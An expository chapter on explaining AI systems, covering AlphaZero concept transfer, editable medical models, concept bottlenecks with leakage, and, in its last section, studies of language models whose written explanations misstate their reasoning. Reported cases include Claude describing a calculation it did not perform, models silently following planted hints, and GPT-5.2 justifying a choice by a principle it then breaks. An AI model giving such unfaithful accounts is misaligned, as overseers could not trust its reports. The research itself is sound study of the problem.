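Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a small set of weights on the network's internal numbers that scored the chosen line higher at every step.

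For example, suppose a layer produces only three numbers, which are (2, 1, 5) for the chosen line and (2, 4, 1) for a rejected one. The weights (0, 0, 1) give the lines scores of 5 and 1, so the third number may represent what made the chosen line better.

This produced many candidates, most of them useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. The concept passed if this version learned more from those positions than from random ones. The second filter tested for novelty, keeping only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's own games described better than patterns from human games did. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1%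 of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved a new set. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

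| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up her queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". He or she solved none of the four puzzles for the concept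 before studying AlphaZero's calculations, and two of four new ones afterwards.

The experiment is encouraging but weak. Schut and colleagues describe no human control group, so the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second set. They acknowledge that the first set may also have primed players to look for strange moves in general. Their test on the early version of AlphaZero avoided this problem by comparing concept training with training on random positions. Other grandmasters could have studied random positions as a control group. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, showed no change on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small because results this varied would normally give at least 0.3. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

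The scoring also measured a form of simulatability, since players got points for predicting AlphaZero's move. It did not measure whether they won more games afterwards. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it, which the researchers attributed to "overthinking". These players may have partly learned the idea without trusting it enough to use it.

### When experts have to change their mental models

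Most explanations in earlier cases translated a system's output into terms users already knew. Such an explanation of the bishop move might be that it provokes a weakness near the king. This is true and any strong player would understand it, but provoking a weakness is an old idea. The grandmaster was surprised by how AlphaZero combined it with other plans. When Schut and colleagues compared the concept with familiar ones, the strongest links were to "space" and "recapture", and neither label would lead a player to find the move.

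They argue that any description in words will resemble existing ideas, because words come with those ideas attached. They therefore taught by example and relied on the grandmasters to work out what the puzzles had in common. The grandmasters had to change their mental models to fit the examples, so the explanation did not have to fit the models they already had.

The puzzles for each concept may not have contained a single new idea to learn. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what unites them. AlphaZero may partly be combining known ideas with more calculation than a human can manage, in which case players could copy some of its moves without learning a new concept. The early version of AlphaZero did better after concept training, which suggests that the examples had something in common, but examples that help a neural network may not help a person.

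Experts also need to know when not to follow the system. AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent and does not tire, so it will defend a complicated position for hours. A grandmaster who is short of time may do better with a simpler move, even if it is slightly worse in theory. A program that is stronger than humans can also be unreliable in some positions. Schut and colleagues cite work showing that AlphaZero may be vulnerable to deliberately altered positions.

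Chess players can test a new idea by playing it or checking it with another program, but doctors would find this much harder. If a system diagnosed an illness better than they can and relied on a pattern that contradicted their training, they might be wrong to dismiss the pattern. They would still need evidence from patients before changing how they practise, and gathering it could take years.

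## Pneumonia and knee X-ray models built around doctors' knowledge

When a computer finds a pattern that contradicts doctors' training, the pattern may be a new discovery, or it may be dangerous to rely on. American researchers faced this problem in the 1990s with programs that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Some later designs address it by letting doctors shape part of the model and learning the rest from data.

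Such designs could be called "grey-box", but the term has several meanings. Engineers use it for a model whose form comes from known science and whose numbers come from data. For example, an engineer modeling how a house cools can use the physical rule that heat loss is proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and fit the constant to thermometer readings. Broniatowski uses the term for a system that gives users a rationale tied to their goals without showing them the full mechanism.

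The two medical designs in this section are grey-box in the wider sense that their content comes partly from data and partly from experts. Doctors correct what the pneumonia model has learned, and they choose the terms the knee model has to use. Neither design exactly fits either of the narrower meanings of grey-box, because no law of medicine dictates its form and it does not tell a doctor what an output means for her patient.

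### How asthma came to look protective

The pneumonia project was meant to identify which patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely recover at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers also tried a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

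Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher than average. A program that treated asthma as a sign of low risk when deciding whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that lowered their death rate.

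The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other patterns needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, because they could see and change the weight it gave asthma.

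Testing the networks on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because asthmatic patients in the test data had received intensive care too. The rule met Hammond's correspondence standard because it matched the outcomes of treated patients, but the doctors needed to know what would happen without treatment. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the same model would suit a health insurer, which presumably wants to predict outcomes under usual care. Doctors would have to repair the model before using it to choose treatments.

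### One curve for each fact

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible model that people can still read. Logistic regression gives each fact a single weight, so each extra year of age adds the same amount to the total. An *additive model* replaces the weight with a curve, which can stay flat until the age of 50 and then climb. Their version also includes some pairs of facts:

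log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a starting value, fⱼ is the curve for fact xⱼ, and fᵢⱼ is a coloured map for two facts together. The log-odds play the same role as the total z in the letting agency's formula. The computer fits the curves first, then ranks every possible pair by how much of the remaining error it would explain, and adds the best ones. For pneumonia it used 46 facts and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, including age and cancer. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest, and two separate curves could not show this.

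The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model on data from 195,901 patients to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table compares the AUC of their models with that of logistic regression and of two black boxes that combine many decision trees.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
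| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The differences between the models are small, and the readable additive model performed almost as well as the black boxes on both tasks. The comparison did not include the neural networks of the 1990s, but those had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients, so the additive model roughly matches them.

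Expert knowledge did not always improve predictions. For the original project, doctors had divided age and other measurements into ranges they considered clinically meaningful. When Caruana and colleagues trained the additive model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

### Reading and editing a curve

A doctor reads a curve by finding the patient's value on the horizontal axis and the points it adds on the vertical axis. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35 points. The other points in this example are invented. The starting value of −2.20 corresponds to a risk of 10%.

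| Contribution | As learned | Asthma set to zero | Asthma raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Fast breathing | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Total | −1.65 | −1.25 | −0.85 |
| Risk of death | 16% | 22% | 30% |

If the hospital admits everyone whose risk is above 20%, it would send this patient home under the unedited model and admit her under either edited version. The data cannot settle the harder choice between zero and +0.40, because they include few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care.

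An edit like setting the asthma curve to zero changes the calculation itself, so the doctor gets a model that makes more sense to her and an explanation that still correctly describes how it works. The rationales in the Frogger study also made sense to people, but they did not change the frog's table of numbers.

The curves also revealed problems nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, probably because these patients also got earlier or more intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports the same pattern for heart disease. The rule-learning program of the 1990s had not produced rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the researchers had not noticed these patterns. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Staff had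 apparently entered zero whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it.

Doctors can feasibly read every curve in a model with 56 terms, but the model for hospital readmission has more than 4,000, so Caruana and colleagues list the terms that add most to one patient's risk. For one high-risk patient, the top six were all drugs, including several used in chemotherapy, so a doctor could guess that she had cancer and was not responding well. Such a list explains a single prediction, but it does not give doctors a practical way to check the whole model for other problems like the one with asthma.

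*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors edit a model's curves without writing code. It shows how each edit affects accuracy, overall and for particular groups, and keeps a record so that users can undo any change. The researchers and a physician used it on the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma and raised the curve for patients over 100, whose predicted risk had dropped to that of people 30 years younger. The second edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 patients in the sample, turning two correct predictions into false alarms. The tool also showed that the edit affected women disproportionately, since more of them live that long.

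Another physician edited a model, trained on data from 26,564 children, that predicts which children will need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors wait to see whether medicine brings a fever down before they treat for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. For very low blood pressure, where many readings are errors, the physician kept the predicted risk high because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that the opposite choice might be right for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. In 2022 they planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for use in a large hospital.

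### Curves that may only rise

One of GAM Changer's most popular tools makes part of a curve *monotonic*, so that it only rises or only falls. Designers can also impose this constraint on a model before training. The constraint is a simple way to build in medical knowledge, because a doctor may be sure that a higher fever never means lower risk, even without knowing how much risk each degree adds.

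The tool makes the smallest change that removes every dip, giving more weight to values that more patients have. Suppose the curve gives 0.8 points to each of 30 children at one temperature and only 0.5 points to each of 10 children at a slightly higher one. The tool gives both groups the weighted average, (30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.5)/40 = 0.725. The 10 children with the higher temperature now score higher, but the other 30 score slightly lower. To avoid lowering anyone's predicted risk, a doctor would have to raise the dip by hand.

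A monotonic constraint is wrong when the true relationship changes direction. Sepsis can cause a high temperature or a dangerously low one, so the curve relating temperature to risk is U-shaped. If designers forced the whole curve to rise, the model could not give a child with a very low temperature a higher risk than a child with a normal one. Broniatowski notes that such constraints may suit the response to a drug dose but not a wave, and that designers need to know the subject to tell which case they have. GAM Changer makes this error less likely by letting users constrain one side of the U at a time.

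Smoothing a curve too much can remove useful information, even when the curve never falls. In the sepsis model, risk stayed level for children who took between 8 and 28 more breaths a minute than normal for their age. The physician recognised this range as typical of asthma and bronchiolitis, which seldom call for sepsis treatment. She or he used the monotonic tool because it kept the level stretch, which a straight upward line would have removed.

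### What an edit can get wrong

Doctors who edit a model can remove a pattern that is true. People over 100 may survive pneumonia better than people of 90, since both research teams mention that they may be unusually robust, but the data include too few of them to tell. The physicians raised the predicted risk for this group anyway because they feared denying care to patients who needed it. That is a reasonable decision about safety, but it does not add to knowledge of old age. If doctors removed every pattern that surprised them, they would never learn from a model as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. The asthma edit has better support because the researchers knew how intensive care had produced the pattern.

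Some people remove a pattern from a model even though they think it is real. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The model gave lower scores to people with almost no debt, and five of the seven thought this made sense because such people have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the scores anyway. One explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." Another participant worried that people could "just add whatever relationship they want". The tool records who changed what, but not whether the changes were right.

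Caruana and colleagues warn that if designers remove a fact and retrain the model, the curves for correlated facts will change. If they deleted asthma from the data, the model could learn much of the same pattern from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also among the 46 facts. Asthmatic patients might still get a falsely low risk, and there would no longer be an asthma curve to alert anyone. Setting the asthma curve to zero in the finished model leaves the other curves unchanged. But a patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease would still get a lower score from the lung disease curve until someone edited that as well.

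### A network that has to name what it sees

Additive models need inputs that already mean something to doctors, such as age or temperature. An X-ray consists of pixels, and a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on this kind of data.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts the severity of a patient's arthritis from a knee X-ray in two steps. A neural network first estimates ten findings that radiologists use, including bone spurs and narrowing of the space in the joint. A smaller network then predicts the severity from those ten numbers alone. The findings form a *bottleneck* because all the information from the image has to pass through them. The radiologists only had to mark findings on example images, whereas MYCIN's experts had to put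 their reasoning into rules.

With this design, a radiologist can see that the model found a bone spur, but not how it calculated that from the pixels. The knee grader is a small neural network, so she cannot read its weights as she could read a curve. But she can change a finding and see how that affects the grade.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two steps. *Independent* training teaches the grader from the radiologists' own findings, while *sequential* training teaches it from the detector's estimates, including their mistakes. *Joint* training adjusts both networks together to minimise

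error in the grade + λ × error in the findings,

where λ sets how much the findings matter. The researchers used 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 patients. They also tested the method on photographs of 200 species of bird, with 112 features such as wing colour as the concepts.

| Training | Typical error in the knee grade (scale of 0–3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
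| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays, but it did on bird images. Knee X-rays suit this method well because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the knee images to match a standard network trained on all of them, which offsets some of the work of labelling.

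That burden is still considerable. For most findings, the data contain only one reader's opinion. Readers looked for findings other than joint narrowing only in patients whose X-rays had met the standard threshold for arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. They also dropped eight findings that were too rare for the detector to learn, including cysts, so the model has no term for a cyst even if it matters for a particular patient.

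Designers could try to avoid the labelling by training an ordinary network and looking for the findings inside it afterwards, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero. When Koh and colleagues tried this with probes, the probes' estimates had an average correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' findings, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck. With a probe, a radiologist also can't reliably change one finding and see its effect on the grade.

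### Correcting a finding

If the model marks a bone spur that the radiologist recognizes as a flaw in the image, she can set that finding to zero and the grader will recalculate. Koh and colleagues call this *intervention*. They simulated it by replacing the detector's estimates with the findings stored in the data. Correcting two findings reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

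The training method affected how much corrections helped. When the researchers replaced all ten findings with the true values, the independent model did best because its grader had been trained on radiologists' findings. In a joint model with λ reduced to 0.01, the corrections slightly increased the error. That model's numbers no longer closely matched the findings they were named after, so its grader could not use the true values correctly.

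The simulation probably makes the method look better than it would be in practice. The stored values were right by definition, but a radiologist makes mistakes and has to notice which finding is wrong. Some stored values also hinted at the answer, since many of the zeros meant only that neither of the patient's knees had ever met the threshold for arthritis. Koh and colleagues write that proving the benefit of working with a radiologist would take more careful studies with people.

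Some corrections may have little effect even when they are right. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes a more recent system for grading knees that relies mainly on joint narrowing, as clinicians do. When its developers removed all its measurements of sclerosis, a hardening of the bone, its grades hardly changed. A radiologist who corrected the sclerosis finding would therefore see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that the system had not used her correction.

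### When a concept carries a hidden message

Joint training can go wrong because the detector's estimates are decimals, which can carry extra information, a problem researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the detector learns to output 0.90 for a bone spur on its own and 0.99 for a spur with a cyst. Both numbers count as "spur present", so the detector's accuracy on spurs is perfect, but the grader can learn that 0.99 means a worse knee. If a radiologist then confirms the spur by entering 1.0, she unknowingly reports a cyst as well.

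*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that. During training, it may learn to encode clues about the spread in its aggressiveness score. A doctor could then no longer supervise the recommendation, because it would depend on information she could not see.

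Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much a concept's score reveals about the answer with how much the true concept reveals:

leakage = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. The true concept is c, and the model's score for it is ĉ. If knowing whether there is a spur removes 30% of the uncertainty about the grade, but the detector's score removes 45%, the leakage is 0.15. A similar measure shows how much the concepts reveal about one another.

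Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of shapes, and both got every concept and every answer right. The researchers then replaced the models' concept scores with the exact true values. One model lost no accuracy, but the other's accuracy fell 67 percentage points short of what the true concepts allowed, because its final step had relied on the decimals in those scores.

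Researchers found more leakage when training put little weight on the concepts, when the list of concepts was incomplete, and when the final step was too simple for the task. Increasing the weight on the concepts reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Models that represent each concept by a long list of numbers can carry even more hidden information. In one such model, researchers could remove up to 90% of the bird concepts with almost no loss of accuracy, which suggests that its accuracy depended little on the named concepts.

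The simplest remedy for leakage is to round every concept to yes or no before the final step. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this ad hoc. But in *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues tested six designs in November 2026 and found almost no leakage in those that round. The table shows how rounding affected the accuracy of the final answers.

| Images | Rounded concepts | Unrounded concepts | Standard network |
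|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Objects from 20 or so everyday categories (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| Objects from 158 classes (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

On birds, rounding lowered scores little or not at all. The drop was much larger on PartImageNet (last row) because its concepts carry too little information to identify its classes. It has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and even a model that knew the true value of every concept would reach only about 12%. The unrounded models scored above 70%, so most of their success must have come from information that the concepts' names do not mention. A low score after rounding is therefore a sign that the experts' list of concepts is incomplete.

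Even with rounding, a detector may respond to the wrong part of an image. Alshami and colleagues checked which parts of an image influenced each concept. By their main method, only about 40% of the influence came from the correct part of the bird, and about 5% from the correct part in Pascal-Part, though the figures vary with the method. They also tested the models on pictures altered to give a bird one feature that its species normally lacks. The models recognised the new feature about a third of the time or less, which was worse than chance. They had apparently learned which features go with which species instead of learning to detect each feature. A knee model with the same fault might report a bone spur because the whole joint looks arthritic. Its findings would then be least reliable for unusual patients, when a radiologist most needs them.

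A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, one of which scored almost zero because it ignored its concepts and predicted the answer directly from the image. Developers therefore need to measure leakage and check that changing a concept changes the answer.

### Whether doctors decide better

These studies provide much more evidence about the models than about the doctors who would use them. Caruana and colleagues measured how accurate the predictions were, and Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist. Wang and colleagues found that seven data scientists considered GAM Changer easy and enjoyable to use, but they did not test whether it improved anyone's decisions.

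*Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reviews broader research on experts and AI and concludes that explanation techniques have rarely been effective in practice. Experts often rejected explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task, and some explanations led them to rely on the system too much. Concept models partly avoid the first problem because they use terms that radiologists already know. But they may make overreliance worse, since a familiar term such as "bone spur" is easy to believe even when the detector has responded to the wrong part of the image.

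In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, people who could see the model's weights were worse at correcting its biggest mistake, which suggests a similar risk with readable curves. Those participants were laypeople who saw the weights while pricing apartments. The physicians who repaired the pneumonia and sepsis models knew the subject, had time to discuss each curve with colleagues, and were looking for faults. Doctors may therefore benefit more from a readable model when inspecting it before a hospital adopts it than when treating a patient. To test this, researchers could plant errors like the asthma rule in a model and count how many doctors catch them in each setting.

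## Language models that explain their own answers

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A radiologist can ask a concept model only about the findings its designers built into it, but a language model will produce an explanation of almost any answer on request. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares one such explanation with the model's internal activity.

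The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It correctly answered 95. They then asked how it had got that, and its reply described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

Inside the model, they found two calculations running in parallel:

- One estimated the size of the sum. It treated the numbers as about 36 and about 60, and arrived at something near 92.
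- The other worked out only the last digit, from a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither calculation carries a 1.

The researchers found these steps by looking for *features*, patterns of internal activity that appear when the text involves a particular thing, such as a number ending in 6. They also altered some features to see whether the output changed, which the AlphaZero probes could not do. When the model was completing a date, they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the feature for "9 plus 9", and the year in its output changed from 1995 to 1998.

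Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying. It had no such examples for doing sums in a single step, so it developed its own method. Ordinary training of this kind includes no check that the explanation matches the calculation. People also misreport their own reasons, as the experiments with stockings and photographs showed, but they learned carrying by doing it.

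### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning that a language model writes before its answer can influence that answer, while an explanation written afterward cannot. Language models generate text in small pieces, and each new piece depends on all the text before it. If a model first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it can use that line in later steps, much as a person uses notes on paper. Researchers call such text a *chain of thought*. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before they answer, which often improves the answers.

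Written reasoning can therefore be part of the process it describes, but it isn't always, and Anthropic found examples of both. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps matched its internal activity, which included a feature for the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no sign of. When they supplied a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. A reader would find this hard to detect, because the steps run in the usual order and end at the stated answer.

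Failing to find a calculation does not prove that there wasn't one. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. In 2025, understanding the results for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human work. Most research on written reasoning has therefore tested models from the outside.

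### Hints that go unmentioned

Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early test of this kind in 2023. They biased a model's answers by adding cues to the questions, then checked whether its explanations mentioned the cues. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when researchers add a line saying that a professor favours C. If its explanation justifies C using only the facts of the question, it leaves out the cue that changed the answer.

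*Lie to Me* (2026) reports such a test on 12 reasoning models. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought explicitly acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1, an older model from the same developer as DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases.

Someone who relied on the written reasoning would thus have missed the hint in about three cases out of ten. The figure depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. A language model graded the answers for the main result, and a second grading procedure gave an average of 82.6%.

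These rates don't measure how much of a model's reasoning is faithful overall. A chain of thought that mentions the hint may leave out other influences, and one that omits it may still describe some steps correctly. The test also stops working when models no longer follow the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the "vanishing signal problem" in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company conceded that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning was faithful.

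### Whether such texts are explanations at all

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, the computer scientist Advait Sarkar (2024) thinks it is a mistake to call a model's accounts of its own answers explanations. He argues that when a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts a suitable continuation of the conversation. A genuine explanation would draw on the training data, weights or internal activity behind the answer, and the model's text cannot reflect that information if the model has no access to it while writing. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may produce a better-argued answer, but Sarkar thinks the explanation still has no basis in the mechanism that produced the answer. He calls such texts *exoplanations* because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

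His example of the harm is the New York lawyers who submitted a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that he could find it in legal databases such as Westlaw. The lawyer treated this reply as a check on the earlier output, but it was only more text generated by ChatGPT.

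Sarkar is right that asking a model for an explanation does not guarantee a report of the process behind its answer, but his argument doesn't show that such a report is impossible. When a typical language model writes an explanation, it works from both the visible text and internal numbers that it computed while producing the earlier text, including some of those behind the answer. Information about the process is therefore at least partly available to the model, and experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses it in its explanation.

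A medical example from the research on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how hard it is to tell from a single case whether a model's explanation draws on access to its own workings. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs on her right side, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model answered visual disturbances and explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but researchers found features for it inside the model. When they suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a sign of gallbladder disease. The model's explanation therefore included something that had driven its answer. But any doctor reading the case would have named the same condition, so the model could have produced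 this explanation without any access to its own workings.

Sarkar does not want to ban such texts. If a program writes a spreadsheet formula, the user needs to know what the formula does far more than how the language model produced it. For other requests, he proposes that the system first state that it cannot explain its own behaviour and then give arguments for and against its answer for the user to weigh. These arguments would be close to what Broniatowski calls interpretations. For checking answers, Sarkar prefers tools that don't depend on the model, such as links to sources.

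### Explanations that help predict the model

Mayne and colleagues approach the question from the other end. They define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. This is simulatability under another name, and it allows them to test models that no longer fall for hints. The test works as follows:

1. A model receives a case, such as a description of a patient, and gives a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. It might judge that the patient has heart disease, for example.
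2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same set of data, which differs in at most two facts.
3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first case and answer and predicts what the first model will decide about the similar case.
4. The predictor makes this prediction again with the explanation in front of it.
5. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual decision.

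The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

(accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, they have gained 6 of the 20 percentage points available, so the score is 30%. A score of 100% would mean explanations made the model perfectly predictable, and a negative score would mean they misled people on average.

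Mayne and colleagues used five predictors to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases came from real records on subjects such as diabetes, income and staff turnover, and the rest were moral dilemmas. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with scores from 11% to 37%. The result was similar when predictors saw chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. By subject, scores ranged from 6% for the moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

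Some explanations misled all five predictors. Mayne and colleagues call these "highly misleading", and they made up 6% to 8% of the explanations from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 15% of those from the smallest open model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle and apparently because of the victims' sex.

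The wider data mostly don't support the impression from cases like this that models hide socially awkward reasons. In the income-prediction task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble expressing how they used the facts most relevant to the task.

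Part of the unpredictability comes from randomness, since a model can give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 78%. The explanations scored 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

### What another model's explanation can do

An explanation might help a predictor only because it contains useful facts about heart disease or income. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family (a series such as GPT-5 or Gemma 3). The original explanations should help more than the replacements if they contain something only the original model could supply.

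| Models whose decisions the predictors had to predict | Score with their own explanations | Score with explanations from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in all five families, even against explanations from stronger models. The advantage also appeared for Gemma 3, which does not write reasoning before it answers, so the advantage cannot come only from rereading a chain of thought. This is evidence against Sarkar's claim that a model's explanations can never reflect how it reached its answer.

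But the table also shows that the advantage is small. The replacement explanations came from models with no access to the original model's workings, yet they provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar with a different task. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a predictor had to give each model's exact answer to another question about the same passage. They compared the models' own explanations with *feature attributions*, which alter the passage to find the parts that most influenced an answer. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the predictor's accuracy.

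| What the predictor saw | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning before its answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| The most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The model's explanation after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential text that another model had rewritten fluently | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

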